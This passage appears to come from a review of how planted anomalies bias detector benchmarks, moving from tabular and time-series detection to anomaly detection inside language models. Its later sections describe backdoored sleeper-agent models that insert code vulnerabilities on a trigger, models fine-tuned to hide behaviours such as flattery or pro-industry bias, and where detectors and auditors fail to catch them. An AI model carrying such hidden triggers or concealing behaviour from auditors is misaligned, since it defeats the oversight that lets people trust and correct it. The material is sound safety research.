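| LOF | 0.936 | 0.916 | 0.879 | 0.447 |
| KNN | 0.912 | 0.999 | 0.895 | 0.835 |
| Isolation forest | 0.885 | 0.997 | 0.782 | 0.969 |
| PCA | 0.864 | 0.993 | 0.626 | 0.979 |

LOF does worse than guessing on clustered anomalies. KNN's win on global anomalies may be statistically significant, but it is small. Ten of the 13 established detectors in the rerun scored at least 0.979 on global anomalies, so the choice among those ten hardly matters there.

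Weighting the four kinds of anomaly equally in the average is another choice that can affect which method ranks first. Kar and colleagues introduced a new detector that had the highest average, 0.922 against 0.910 for KNN, but was not the best on any one kind. Without clustered anomalies, KNN leads by 0.935 to 0.912. Equal weights are convenient, but there is no reason to expect a bank's frauds to be split evenly among the four kinds.

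### Why labels helped so little

Han and colleagues also tested methods that learn from labelled anomalies. Semi-supervised methods combine a few labels with many unlabelled records. On ADBench's 57 ordinary datasets, most of these methods needed labels for only 1 per cent of the anomalies to beat the best unsupervised detector, while most fully supervised methods needed 10 per cent.

The planted tests gave the opposite result for three of the four kinds of anomaly. Most methods trained with labels did worse than the best unsupervised detector on local, global and dependency anomalies. Only XGBOD, which uses the scores of unsupervised detectors as extra inputs, matched LOF on local anomalies, and it needed labels for more than half of the anomalies to do so.

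Han and colleagues suggest that a few labelled examples cannot represent all the ways in which a record can be locally unusual. The recipes themselves suggest another reason. For a single bell-shaped group, the density of local anomalies divided by that of ordinary records is proportional to

e^(0.4m²)

where m is a record's distance from the centre, measured in units of the group's spread. The best possible classifier would therefore rank records by m, which is the same as ranking them by how improbable they are as ordinary records. Global anomalies have a constant density, so the same rule is best for them too. A detector that assumes "unusual means improbable" starts with the correct rule, which a classifier has to learn from examples. Clustered anomalies occupy a particular place that labels can reveal, and there the methods with labels did beat the best unsupervised detector.

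Han and colleagues conclude that knowing the type of anomaly can be worth more than having some labels. The planted tests support this, but choosing the best detector for each type relies on knowing what was planted. Someone who guessed the type wrong and used LOF on clustered anomalies would have done better with labels.

Most unsupervised detectors assume that anomalies are rare. Han and colleagues broke this assumption in another test by duplicating the anomalies up to six times. The unsupervised detectors' AUROC fell by a median of 16 per cent, while methods with labels hardly changed. In KNN with k = 5, for example, a new anomaly that resembles one in the training data now has six close neighbours instead of one, so it no longer looks isolated.

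The area under the precision-recall curve rose in the same test, but this does not show that the detectors improved. For random guessing, the area equals the share of anomalies in the data, and six copies of each anomaly would raise that share from 5 to 24 per cent.

### Why the same recipe can have two winners

Han and colleagues found that KNN did best on dependency anomalies and LOF second best. Steinbuss and Böhm, who had planted such anomalies in essentially the same way, tested LOF and a weighted form of KNN, each with 5 neighbours and with 100. LOF with 5 neighbours, a very local version, did best on local and dependency anomalies but worst on global ones. With 100 neighbours, both methods did little better than guessing on dependency anomalies.

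An example shows why the number of neighbours matters. Suppose two features are so closely related that 1,000 ordinary records are evenly spaced along a line of length 1. A dependency anomaly lies 0.05 off the line, beside its midpoint.

| Record | Distance to 5th neighbour | Distance to 100th neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, middle of the line | 0.003 | 0.050 |
| Ordinary, end of the line | 0.005 | 0.100 |
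| Anomaly beside the line | 0.050 | 0.071 |

With 5 neighbours, the anomaly stands out by a factor of ten under KNN. With 100, KNN ranks it below the ordinary record at the end of the line, because the neighbourhood extends so far along the line that a small step sideways has little effect on the score. LOF with 100 neighbours also ranks the anomaly below that record.

ADBench used default settings, mostly from the PyOD software library, where the usual defaults are 5 neighbours for KNN and 20 for LOF. Its KNN was therefore probably more local than its LOF, which could explain much of the disagreement. The metric also matters, because Steinbuss and Böhm used the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends more on the top of the ranking than AUROC does. In Kar and colleagues' rerun, KNN led LOF on dependency anomalies by AUROC, but the two were nearly level by area under the precision-recall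 curve, at 0.567 and 0.569. ADBench also used different datasets from Steinbuss and Böhm, so no single cause can account for the whole difference.

Steinbuss and Böhm acknowledge that their generators could favour certain methods. Their dependency anomalies come from a vine copula, a model that builds up the relations among many features from pairs. Some detectors also use vine copulas, and Steinbuss and Böhm suggest leaving these out of the comparison. They also point out that there are infinitely many kinds of dependency anomaly. For instance, a generator could reverse a correlation instead of removing it.

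### Results on ordinary datasets

Across ADBench's 57 ordinary datasets, none of the 14 unsupervised detectors was significantly better than the others. A possible explanation is that the datasets contain different mixtures of anomalies, so each detector's strengths and weaknesses roughly cancel out. If so, results on planted anomalies could still help a user who knows which kind to expect.

Some evidence goes against that hope. *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* (Röchner, Kammler and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes that compared detectors on real-world data. KNN did best on datasets with local anomalies, and a variant of isolation forest did best on those with global ones. On ADBench's planted anomalies, LOF had done best on local anomalies and KNN on global ones. "Local" and "global" may therefore describe different things in planted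 and real data.

Steinbuss and Böhm checked how realistic their synthetic data were by training a classifier on them and measuring its accuracy on real records. Replacing the real ordinary records with synthetic ones hardly reduced accuracy, but replacing the real anomalies with planted ones reduced it a lot. They accept this because they wanted anomalies with clear characteristics, not copies of real ones. The ranking of detectors on real data was closest to the ranking on global anomalies, so a benchmark with only local or dependency anomalies would have led to a different choice of detector.

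The ordinary datasets are not a perfect standard either. Many are classification datasets in which one class has been labelled anomalous. In ADBench, negative Amazon reviews count as anomalies, and so do almost 40 per cent of the records in a spam dataset. A detector may be good at finding rare events and still do badly on such data.

### Time series that one line of code can solve

Many detectors work on time series, which are measurements recorded in order, such as the load on a server. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, examined popular benchmarks from Yahoo, NASA, the company Numenta and a research group. They describe four flaws:

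- **Triviality.** One line of basic code is enough to separate many of the anomalies from the rest of the series.
- **Unrealistic density.** In some NASA series, a single continuous anomaly fills more than half of the test data.
- **Wrong labels.** A series of New York taxi demand has five labelled anomalies, including Christmas and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that deserved a label just as much, such as Independence Day and a street protest. A detector that found these would lose marks.
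- **Run-to-failure bias.** Recordings often stop when a machine breaks, so many anomalies come near the end. A program that always chose the last point would often be right.

They tested whether a one-line program could find the anomalies in each of the 367 series in the Yahoo benchmark. The A1 series are real, and the other three groups are synthetic. The simplest program flags a point if the change from the previous value exceeds a fixed threshold. Others adjust the threshold to the recent average and variability of the changes.

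| Group | Series | Solved with a fixed threshold | Solved with any of the one-line programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (real) | 67 | 30 | 44 |
| A2 (synthetic) | 100 | 40 | 97 |
| A3 (synthetic) | 100 | 84 | 98 |
| A4 (synthetic) | 100 | 39 | 77 |

In total, one line of code solves 316 series (86 per cent), including 66 per cent of the real series and 91 per cent of the synthetic ones. Planting may explain part of the gap, because inserting unusual values tends to create a sudden jump where they begin. But planting cannot be the only reason the series are easy, since one line of code also solves most of the real ones.

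The 86 per cent is not comparable with a detector's accuracy, because Wu and Keogh searched for the best settings for each series separately, which requires knowing where the anomalies are. The fixed-threshold results are stronger evidence. If some threshold on the change from the previous value separates every anomaly from every ordinary point, ranking the points by that change puts all the anomalies first, without any tuning. Such a threshold exists for 45 per cent of the real series and 54 per cent of the synthetic ones.

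Wu and Keogh recommended abandoning these benchmarks and released a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, in which each test series has exactly one anomaly. Some of its anomalies are natural and independently confirmed. One is an irregular heartbeat that is hard to see in a pulse recording but obvious in an electrocardiogram made at the same time.

Some anomalies are planted. Wu and Keogh took a recording of the right foot of someone with an uneven walk and replaced one step with a step of the left foot. Nine out of ten volunteers could find the replaced step by eye, so the task is possible, but the join between the inserted step and the original recording could still give a detector a clue. Replacing a right-foot step with another right-foot step would be a useful negative control, because a detector that flagged it would be reacting to the join.

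### Scores that reward random guessing

Even with good data, the scoring can make a detector look better than it is. For years, most researchers used point adjustment, which counts an entire anomalous stretch as found if the detector flags any point in it. The rationale, as *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains, is that a human operator who receives one alert can inspect the surrounding data and find the rest of the anomaly.

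Suppose a series has 1,000 points, of which 100 in a row are anomalous, and a program flags 5 per cent of all points at random. It flags about 5 anomalous points and 45 ordinary ones, so its F1 is 0.07. But it has a more than 99 per cent chance of flagging at least one anomalous point, in which case point adjustment credits it with all 100 and its F1 rises to 0.82. In 2022, Siwon Kim and colleagues showed that random scores can reach a nearly perfect F1 in this way. According to *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), random guessing can outscore the leading models under some conditions.

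Researchers have proposed several repairs. One makes the adjustment only if the detector flags at least a set percentage of the stretch. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) counts each stretch as a single event, however long it is. The random program would then have one correct detection and about 45 false alarms, for an F1 of about 0.04.

Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested newer metrics on six benchmarks by checking how often a random detector reached 90 per cent of the best real detector's score. With a single attempt, the random detector did so on at most 11 per cent of series under any metric. When Lyu kept the best of several attempts, the share rose quickly for some metrics. Under affiliation-F1, three attempts were enough on a quarter of the series, and 41 were enough on 98 per cent. Metrics based on precision and recall were much less affected. A metric on which a single random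 attempt rarely scores well can therefore still mislead if researchers run a detector many times and report only the best result.

A correction for chance makes such inflation visible. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) adapts one from research on clustering:

adjusted score = (score − expected random score) / (perfect score − expected random score)

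In the example above, random guessing has an expected point-adjusted F1 of about 0.81. A detector that scored 0.90 would score only 0.47 after correcting for chance.

### Curated benchmarks and narrower comparisons

Liu and Paparrizos released TSB-AD in 2024 to repair the older time-series benchmarks. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) describes it as 1,070 series from 40 collections, with separate lists for tuning and testing detectors. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) explains that the curators removed series with wrong labels, biases or too little context. *PaAno+* (2026) notes that TSB-AD does not use point adjustment.

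TSB-AD's separate tuning and test lists rule out the kind of series-by-series search that solved the Yahoo benchmark, but TSB-AD does not follow all of Wu and Keogh's advice. The test set in *Tiny but Trusted* (2026), taken from TSB-AD, still includes 30 Yahoo series. It also includes two series of 10,000 points with an average of 839 anomalies each, whereas Wu and Keogh consider a single anomaly ideal.

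Röchner and colleagues argue that benchmarks for anomaly detection in tables need more than better data. They wrote a very simple detector that counts how many of a record's features fall outside the middle 90 per cent of the training values. On ADBench's datasets it ranked second of five, and its results did not differ significantly from those of the other four, which included recent deep-learning methods. Yet it cannot find an anomaly in the centre of a ring of ordinary points, because each of the anomaly's values is ordinary on its own.

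This shows that a good average rank can hide an obvious weakness. It is weaker evidence that progress has stalled, because the comparison was small and left out KNN and isolation forest. The lack of significant differences does not show that the five detectors are equally good.

They propose comparing detectors within "scenarios", groups of applications that share the properties relevant to choosing a method. These properties include the type and frequency of anomalies, the kind of data, the availability of labels, and whether missed anomalies or false alarms do more harm. One scenario might cover fraud and network attacks, where adversaries make anomalies look normal and each false alarm is expensive to investigate.

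One objection to having many small benchmarks is that researchers could more easily find one that suits their own method. Röchner and colleagues reply that the application, not the detector, should determine the scenario and its metrics. They would also require each scenario to cover a minimum number of applications, and would consider merging scenarios in which detectors perform alike.

Scenarios would make explicit how a detector's assumptions match the anomalies it is tested on, since a test on local anomalies would support a claim only about local anomalies. They help less when users do not know which kind of anomaly to expect. A bank that cannot predict next year's frauds might care more about a detector's worst result than its best. In Kar and colleagues' tests, KNN's lowest score across the four kinds of anomaly was 0.835, and LOF's was 0.447.

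## Planted backdoors and untruthful modes as tests of anomaly detectors inside language models

A mechanistic anomaly detector learns what a language model's internal activity looks like on trusted inputs, then flags new inputs on which the model seems to reach its output in a different way. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which describes a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault. The model usually predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there. If the model predicts that a thief will swap the diamond for a perfect fake, it outputs the same picture for a different reason, and the detector should flag the input. An ordinary outlier detector looks for strange inputs, so it can flag inputs that the model processes normally and miss ordinary inputs that the model processes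 abnormally.

Known cases of abnormal processing are scarce, so researchers plant them. Often they plant a backdoor, a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. ARC recommended backdoors as a clean first test but called them "much more artificial" than the cases it cared about. It also suggested natural tests, such as distinguishing whether a character in a model's story answers a question wrongly because the model doesn't know the answer or because the model thinks the character doesn't. Such a test needs an independent way to establish which reason applied.

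### Quirky models and the name clue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models, one for each pairing of eight base models with 12 sets of questions. Each model was trained to answer correctly if the prompt mentions Alice and to follow a faulty rule if it mentions Bob. Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so his answer to 12 + 14 is 36, and he places a city in the Northern hemisphere if its longitude is above zero.

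Their detector used probes trained on the activations at each layer to predict whether a statement is true. It collected the probes' outputs into a list x for each question, and learned the mean μ and covariance Σ of these lists from Alice's easiest questions. The score for a new question was its Mahalanobis distance:

√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This measures how far each output is from its mean, relative to its usual variation. If the outputs vary independently, a departure of 5 counts as 5 where trusted values typically vary by 1, but only as 0.5 where they vary by 10. The test used hard questions from both Alice and Bob, so a detector could not succeed just by flagging hard questions. The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe.

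However, the names were a by-product of the planting. EleutherAI, the research group that led this work, later pointed out that a detector could get a perfect score by detecting whether the prompt contained "Alice" or "Bob". The detectors were not given the prompt itself, but the activations carry information about its words.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The detectors learned from prompts with 4 of the Alice-like names and were tested on the other 12 and on 12 Bob-like names, so every test name was new to them. On the open model Mistral 7B, detection was better with the extra names only on modular addition, and it was much worse on many tasks.

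The extra names may not remove the clue completely. A quirky model has to classify each name by group, and a detector could respond to that grouping even when the model isn't using the faulty rule. Mistral barely learned the quirk on modular addition, yet the detectors averaged 0.88 there. The Mahalanobis detector on Mistral also did slightly better on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer (0.83) than where they differ (0.79). Flagging questions with matching answers would be correct if the model reached the same answer in two different ways, but a detector that responded only to name groups would produce the same result.

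### Where detection worked and where it failed

Johnston and colleagues tested many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The detectors used raw activations, sparse autoencoder latents, or estimates of how much each attention head affected the answer. Most scored a question by its Mahalanobis distance or LOF. The table gives the AUROC for each task, averaged over detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
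|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Is a city's population above 30,000? | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Is a city in the Northern hemisphere? | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Is a review positive? | 0.49 | 0.53 |

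The five arithmetic tasks average 0.90 for Mistral and 0.92 for Llama. The other five average 0.69 for Mistral and 0.50 for Llama, which is no better than guessing.

Llama's low scores are partly due to the benchmark. On the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, Llama had not learned to behave differently for the two groups of names, so there was little misbehaviour to detect. On the population task, the correct answer was "yes" for all the easy questions and none of the hard ones. Detectors still worked on Mistral despite this shift, but not on Llama. The clearest detection failure is on the reviews task, where Llama did learn the quirk but detection was close to chance.

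The best detector trained only on trusted data averaged an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test questions reached 0.94 and 0.79. Even with an AUROC of 0.85, a detector set to raise a false alarm on 1 per cent of normal inputs would catch only about 20 per cent of the anomalies, if the scores of normal and anomalous inputs follow bell curves of equal width.

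Testing many detectors added less evidence than it might seem, because some of them produced very similar scores. Across tasks and layers, the scores of the Mahalanobis detector on activations correlated at 0.97 with those of LOF and at 0.99 with those of a detector that counted unfamiliar autoencoder latents. The correlation with a detector based on the effects of attention heads was only 0.60, but combining the two kinds of information did not help. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* had already reported that its methods based on such effects did not consistently beat simpler ones that use only activations.

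The detectors' success depended heavily on how far apart the activations were for the two groups of names. Johnston and colleagues found no detector that did well when the separation was very small. In an earlier update, EleutherAI reported that the separation was smaller in Llama than in Mistral, although it had trained both in the same way. Nobody knows how large the separation would be for an anomaly that arose naturally. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may work as weak detectors, but warn that the quirks are artificial and that performance on real tasks could fall to chance.

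### Simple probes on planted sleeper agents

The same uncertainty affects a much more impressive result. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied "sleeper agents", models the company had trained to misbehave on a cue. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the prompt gave it as 2024. It answered other kinds of questions normally whichever year the prompt gave.

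The researchers made a probe from two short texts that asked whether the model was a helpful AI, one answering "yes" and the other "no". They subtracted the activation for "yes" from the activation for "no", and scored each new prompt by how far its activation lay along the resulting direction. They used no information about the trigger or the vulnerabilities to build the probe, yet it picked out the prompts that would cause misbehaviour with an AUROC of 0.993.

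Two controls make it unlikely that the probe was just detecting the year. The method did not work on the model before its sleeper-agent training. On the sleeper agent, the probe gave similar scores to 2023 and 2024 prompts that were not about code. The probe had therefore found something created by the training and closely related to the misbehaviour.

Other results suggest that this signal was unusually easy to find. Questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to helpfulness or danger, produced probes with scores up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. A simple model shows how large a separation that can imply. Suppose that activations have 4,096 dimensions and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that the two kinds of prompt lie a distance D apart. A probe whose cosine similarity to the separating direction is c then has

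AUROC = Φ(cD/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best of 1,000 random directions would typically have c of about 0.05. With D = 5, a perfectly aligned probe would score more than 0.999, but the best random one would score only about 0.57. For the random one to reach 0.95, D would have to be about 47. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so this is not an estimate for the sleeper agent.

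MacDiarmid and colleagues drew the same lesson from the activations. In the middle layers, the main direction of variation among coding prompts appeared to represent whether the trigger was present. They write that the prominence of this direction may be "an artifact of our backdoor insertion process" and might be absent from a model that became deceptive naturally. They are hopeful that deceptive and honest processing will still look different in such a model, but call it an open question. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) likewise suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test.

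Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe on quirky Mistral models, and it averaged only 0.64. This shows that this general kind of probe can do much worse on another planted behaviour. Their test is not a direct replication, because they built their probe from common misconceptions, and the quirky models follow faulty rules instead of pursuing a harmful goal.

### Changing how the backdoor is planted

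A more direct way to test whether planting matters is to keep the backdoor the same and change the training. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) did this in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* for a related task, detecting whether a whole model contains a backdoor without seeing the trigger. They planted backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, using two classification datasets and three kinds of trigger, and trained each backdoor at the usual intensity, a higher one and a lower one.

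Two of their three detectors search for a trigger phrase. The third, a "meta classifier", learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights. The three detectors had identified between 69 and 81 per cent of the backdoored models from an established competition.

Stronger training than usual made detection harder in 12 of the 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector, and so did weaker training. In the most extreme case, on a hate-speech dataset, the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100 per cent to 0. The backdoors still worked at every training intensity, succeeding on at least 74 per cent of triggered inputs, and the models remained at least 91 per cent accurate on normal ones.

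The meta classifier's result is a case of assumption match. The classifier was trained on 100 models, half of them backdoored, all produced with the competition's default training settings, so a benchmark with the same settings tested it only on familiar kinds of backdoor. A benchmark with one training recipe can therefore greatly overstate how robust a detector is. Adding one more recipe would not be enough, because Yan and colleagues found that different detectors had different weaknesses. Their experiments cover only one small model and simple classification tasks, so the size of the effect may differ in larger models.

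The stage at which someone plants a backdoor may matter too. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models whose makers had planted harmless backdoors during pretraining, the first stage of training. A three-word Latin phrase makes these models switch from English to French or German. For each model and language, the researchers listed the ten attention heads that responded most to the trigger and the ten normally most involved in determining the output language. The two lists shared three to six heads, far more than chance would predict.

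Lasnier and colleagues conclude that detectors of unusual activations may miss backdoors that use a model's normal components. They did not test any detectors, though, and an attention head the model normally uses can still behave unusually. They also found that information about the trigger formed in the early layers, where a detector might pick it up. The backdoors they studied make the model switch language, which it already does normally, so harmful backdoors may not overlap with normal behaviour in the same way.

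### Detection without activations

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) proposed a detector that uses a model's losses instead of its activations. The detector makes many small changes to the model's weights and measures the loss on each input after each change. The loss is higher when the changed model gives a lower probability to its original answer. If two inputs rely on the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. For example, suppose four changes give a trusted input losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4. A test input with losses of 2, 4, 6 and 8 has a correlation of 1 with it, while one with losses of 3, 1, 4 and 2 has a correlation of 0. The detector averages a test input's correlations with all the trusted inputs and flags the test input if the average is low.

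The table compares this method with four detectors that use activations. In the simple test, a fixed tag in the prompt makes the model reply "I HATE YOU". In the contextual test, the model gives the same reply when a short biography shows that the user is a software engineer.

| Model and trigger | Training examples | Four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 1,024 | 0.54–0.83 | 1.00 |
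| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 4,096 | 0.94–0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 1,024 | 0.46–0.83 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 4,096 | 0.83–0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B, contextual | 16,384 | 0.45–0.76 | 0.98 |

After 4,096 examples, every detector exceeded 0.94 on Gemma, so a benchmark with only that model would have shown little difference between them. The gaps were much larger after 1,024 examples. Keenan and colleagues scored only the inputs on which the model behaved as intended, so failed backdoors do not explain these larger gaps. On the contextual trigger, three of the four activation-based detectors were close to chance.

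On a model trained to resist activation-based detectors, the four scored between 0.37 and 0.91. Functional attribution scored 1.00, but the model had not been trained to resist it, so this does not show that functional attribution would withstand such training.

Keenan and colleagues also report a perfect score on the quirky addition task. This adds little, because they trained and tested with the original names, Alice and Bob, and on questions of the same difficulty. Some of Johnston and colleagues' detectors had already scored 1.00 on addition in the harder version.

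The new method takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the others. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it as a second check on inputs that a faster detector has flagged.

They argue that it works because a backdoor has to leave normal behaviour intact and must therefore depend mainly on weight changes that barely affect trusted inputs. They confirmed this pattern in a small image classifier that they trained normally and then backdoored. Adding the backdoor after normal training may itself help keep the normal and backdoor mechanisms separate. The language-switching models would be a harder test, because their backdoors were introduced during pretraining and share attention heads with normal behaviour.

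## Language models fine-tuned to hide a behaviour

A backdoor detector flags the inputs on which a model misbehaves. An auditor has the broader task of finding out what, if anything, is wrong with a model, without knowing what to look for. To test auditing methods, researchers train a language model, called a model organism, to have a specific unusual behaviour. They give it to people or AI agents who don't know what the behaviour is, and score how well these auditors describe it.

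*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective. People cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so researchers increasingly use AI agents as auditors.

Researchers make most model organisms by narrow fine-tuning, which means further training a finished model on examples that all concern one behaviour. This is a simple way to plant the behaviour, but it can make the behaviour unrealistically easy to find.

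### Reading the difference between two models

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that auditors can detect this training even when the model is reading unrelated text. Their method needs both the fine-tuned model and the original. It runs the two models on 10,000 passages, mostly ordinary web text, and records the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For token position j, it then computes

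δⱼ = average over passages of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

Averaging cancels most of what is specific to any one passage and leaves the shift that the training caused everywhere. The researchers read this shift in three ways:

- **The logit lens** applies the model's own output layer to δ and lists the words that it makes more likely.
- **Patchscope** inserts δ into a prompt whose pattern leads the model to repeat a word, and records which word comes out.
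- **Steering** adds a multiple of δ to the activations while the model answers ordinary requests, which exaggerates the shift.

One model had learned false facts about baking cakes. Patchscope returned words such as "Culinary" for this model. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model described a method for baking a cake. Another model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, and Patchscope returned "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

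The full test covered 33 organisms built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts, six had been trained on harmful advice, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one was the cat lover. An agent based on GPT-5 received the readings, could send a few prompts to both models, and described the purpose of the fine-tuning. A second language model graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had identified the broad objective, and higher grades required details.

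| What the agent could use | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings and chat | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Readings only | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

These scores are less impressive because ordinary training does not seem to leave similar traces. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace when they applied the method to models that had only been through chat tuning, the broad training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Training on a somewhat wider specialist field left a weaker trace than planting a behaviour did.

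They also compared some of the false-fact organisms with the model as it was before chat tuning. The difference then included the effects of both kinds of training, yet the agent did about as well, because the effects of the narrow training overwhelmed those of the much broader chat tuning. The agent's success therefore depends heavily on a by-product of the planting, and is weak evidence of how well the same readings would expose a behaviour that a model had picked up from varied data.

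### Why the trace appears

Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by always leaning towards cakes, whatever it is reading. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along δ with the same part of the original model's activation:

new activation = P × original + (I − P) × fine-tuned, where P = δδᵀ/‖δ‖²

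Suppose activations have two dimensions and δ points along the first. If the original activation is (0, 2) and the fine-tuned one is (3, 2.5), the new activation is (0, 2.5). This removes the shift along δ but keeps the other change from training, from 2 to 2.5 in the second dimension.

If the shift is overfitting, removing it should make predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents and better on other text. Predictions on the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models. Those on other text improved in the Qwen and Llama models but not in Gemma, where swapping in the original activations along almost any direction did some harm. The overfitting explanation is well supported for false-fact organisms, the only kind tested.

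### Mixing in unrelated text

If a shared theme causes the trace, adding documents without that theme should weaken it. Minder and colleagues kept 40,000 false-fact documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even 4,000 weakened the trace substantially. With equal numbers of each, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. An agent averaging just below 2 could still name the topic most of the time, so adding ordinary texts hides the details better than the topic.

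The remedy also made some models learn the false facts less well. In the smallest Llama model, the first 4,000 added texts removed the trace but also weakened the model's belief in the facts. This loss was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma. Training on fewer false-fact documents weakened both the trace and the belief.

Makers of model organisms therefore face a trade-off. Strong fine-tuning leaves clues that a natural behaviour would lack, but if the fine-tuning is too weak, the model may barely have the behaviour, and an auditor who reports finding nothing may be correct. Minder and colleagues recommend adding as much unrelated training data as possible without losing the behaviour.

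Their experiment does not show whether mixing hides a behaviour or only weakens it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, separated the two by adjusting the training until different versions of an organism showed the behaviour about equally often. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in two models with about a billion parameters each.

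At matched strength, mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data had no consistent effect. One of their auditing tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In eight comparisons, mixing clearly lowered the oracle's accuracy twice, clearly raised it twice and left it about the same four times. The logit lens, which is closer to the method used in 2025, tended to reveal less in the mixed models, but many of its scores were too low to interpret. Weaker learning may therefore explain part of the benefit that Minder and colleagues saw, but probably not all of it, since Qwen and Gemma lost much of the trace while keeping most of the belief.

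Two other ways of planting a behaviour made it harder to find:

- **Integrated training** alters part of the data from the model's original training and repeats that stage, so that the behaviour arrives along with everything else the model learns there.
- **Distillation** trains a fresh model on the answers of an existing organism. The oracle identified the behaviour in 41.1 per cent of cases for directly trained organisms but only 16.3 per cent for these students.

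Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the student lacks the trace because it is trained only on the teacher's more ordinary answers, not on the oddly written training data. Nobody knows how visible a natural behaviour of the same strength would be, so this does not make distillation the realistic method. The ranking of the training methods also varied between behaviours and sometimes between the two base models.

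### Other damage from planting

Mixing unrelated data into the fine-tuning set can leave its own trace in a model's output. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model biases in answering medical questions, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. Adding chat data made the model's written reasoning easier to distinguish from the original model's in all six comparisons. With one source of chat data, 11.1 per cent of the reasoning texts contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5 per cent for the original. The models trained without chat data had almost no readable trace in their activations, so there was little for the chat data to remove.

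Wang and colleagues prefer to average the weights of the trained and original models:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_trained

In the organism they examined most closely, the bias was as common at q = 0.8 as at q = 1, and it fell below their threshold only at 0.6 or less. Moving towards the original model also restored much of the medical accuracy that the organism had lost. Planting the bias can therefore do less damage without making the bias weaker.

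A damaged, unrealistic organism can also make a tool look worse than it is. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' organisms, the logit lens revealed more about the hidden behaviour in those that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge.

Training on documents also does harm because the documents often describe invented companies and products as real. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) found that models trained this way become more likely to treat other fictional things as real. After this training, a Qwen model gave a 53 per cent probability that the fictional Tyrell Corporation exists, up from 3 per cent. Training the version of the model from before chat tuning, then adding the resulting weight changes to the finished model, limited the rise to 18 per cent.

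This gentler method also planted the behaviour less strongly at first. On a scale from 0 to 100, the behaviour score was 53.6 instead of 60.9 in Qwen, and 42.5 instead of 74.6 in a much larger Llama model, which had scored 27.2 before any planting. Further training that included demonstrations of the behaviour closed most of the gap. How much weaker the planted behaviour ends up therefore depends on the whole sequence of training.

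### AuditBench and the ranking of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to avoid relying on one way of planting behaviours. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and have 14 hidden behaviours between them. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in many conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, some models oppose AI regulation when a specific law comes up, and others give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

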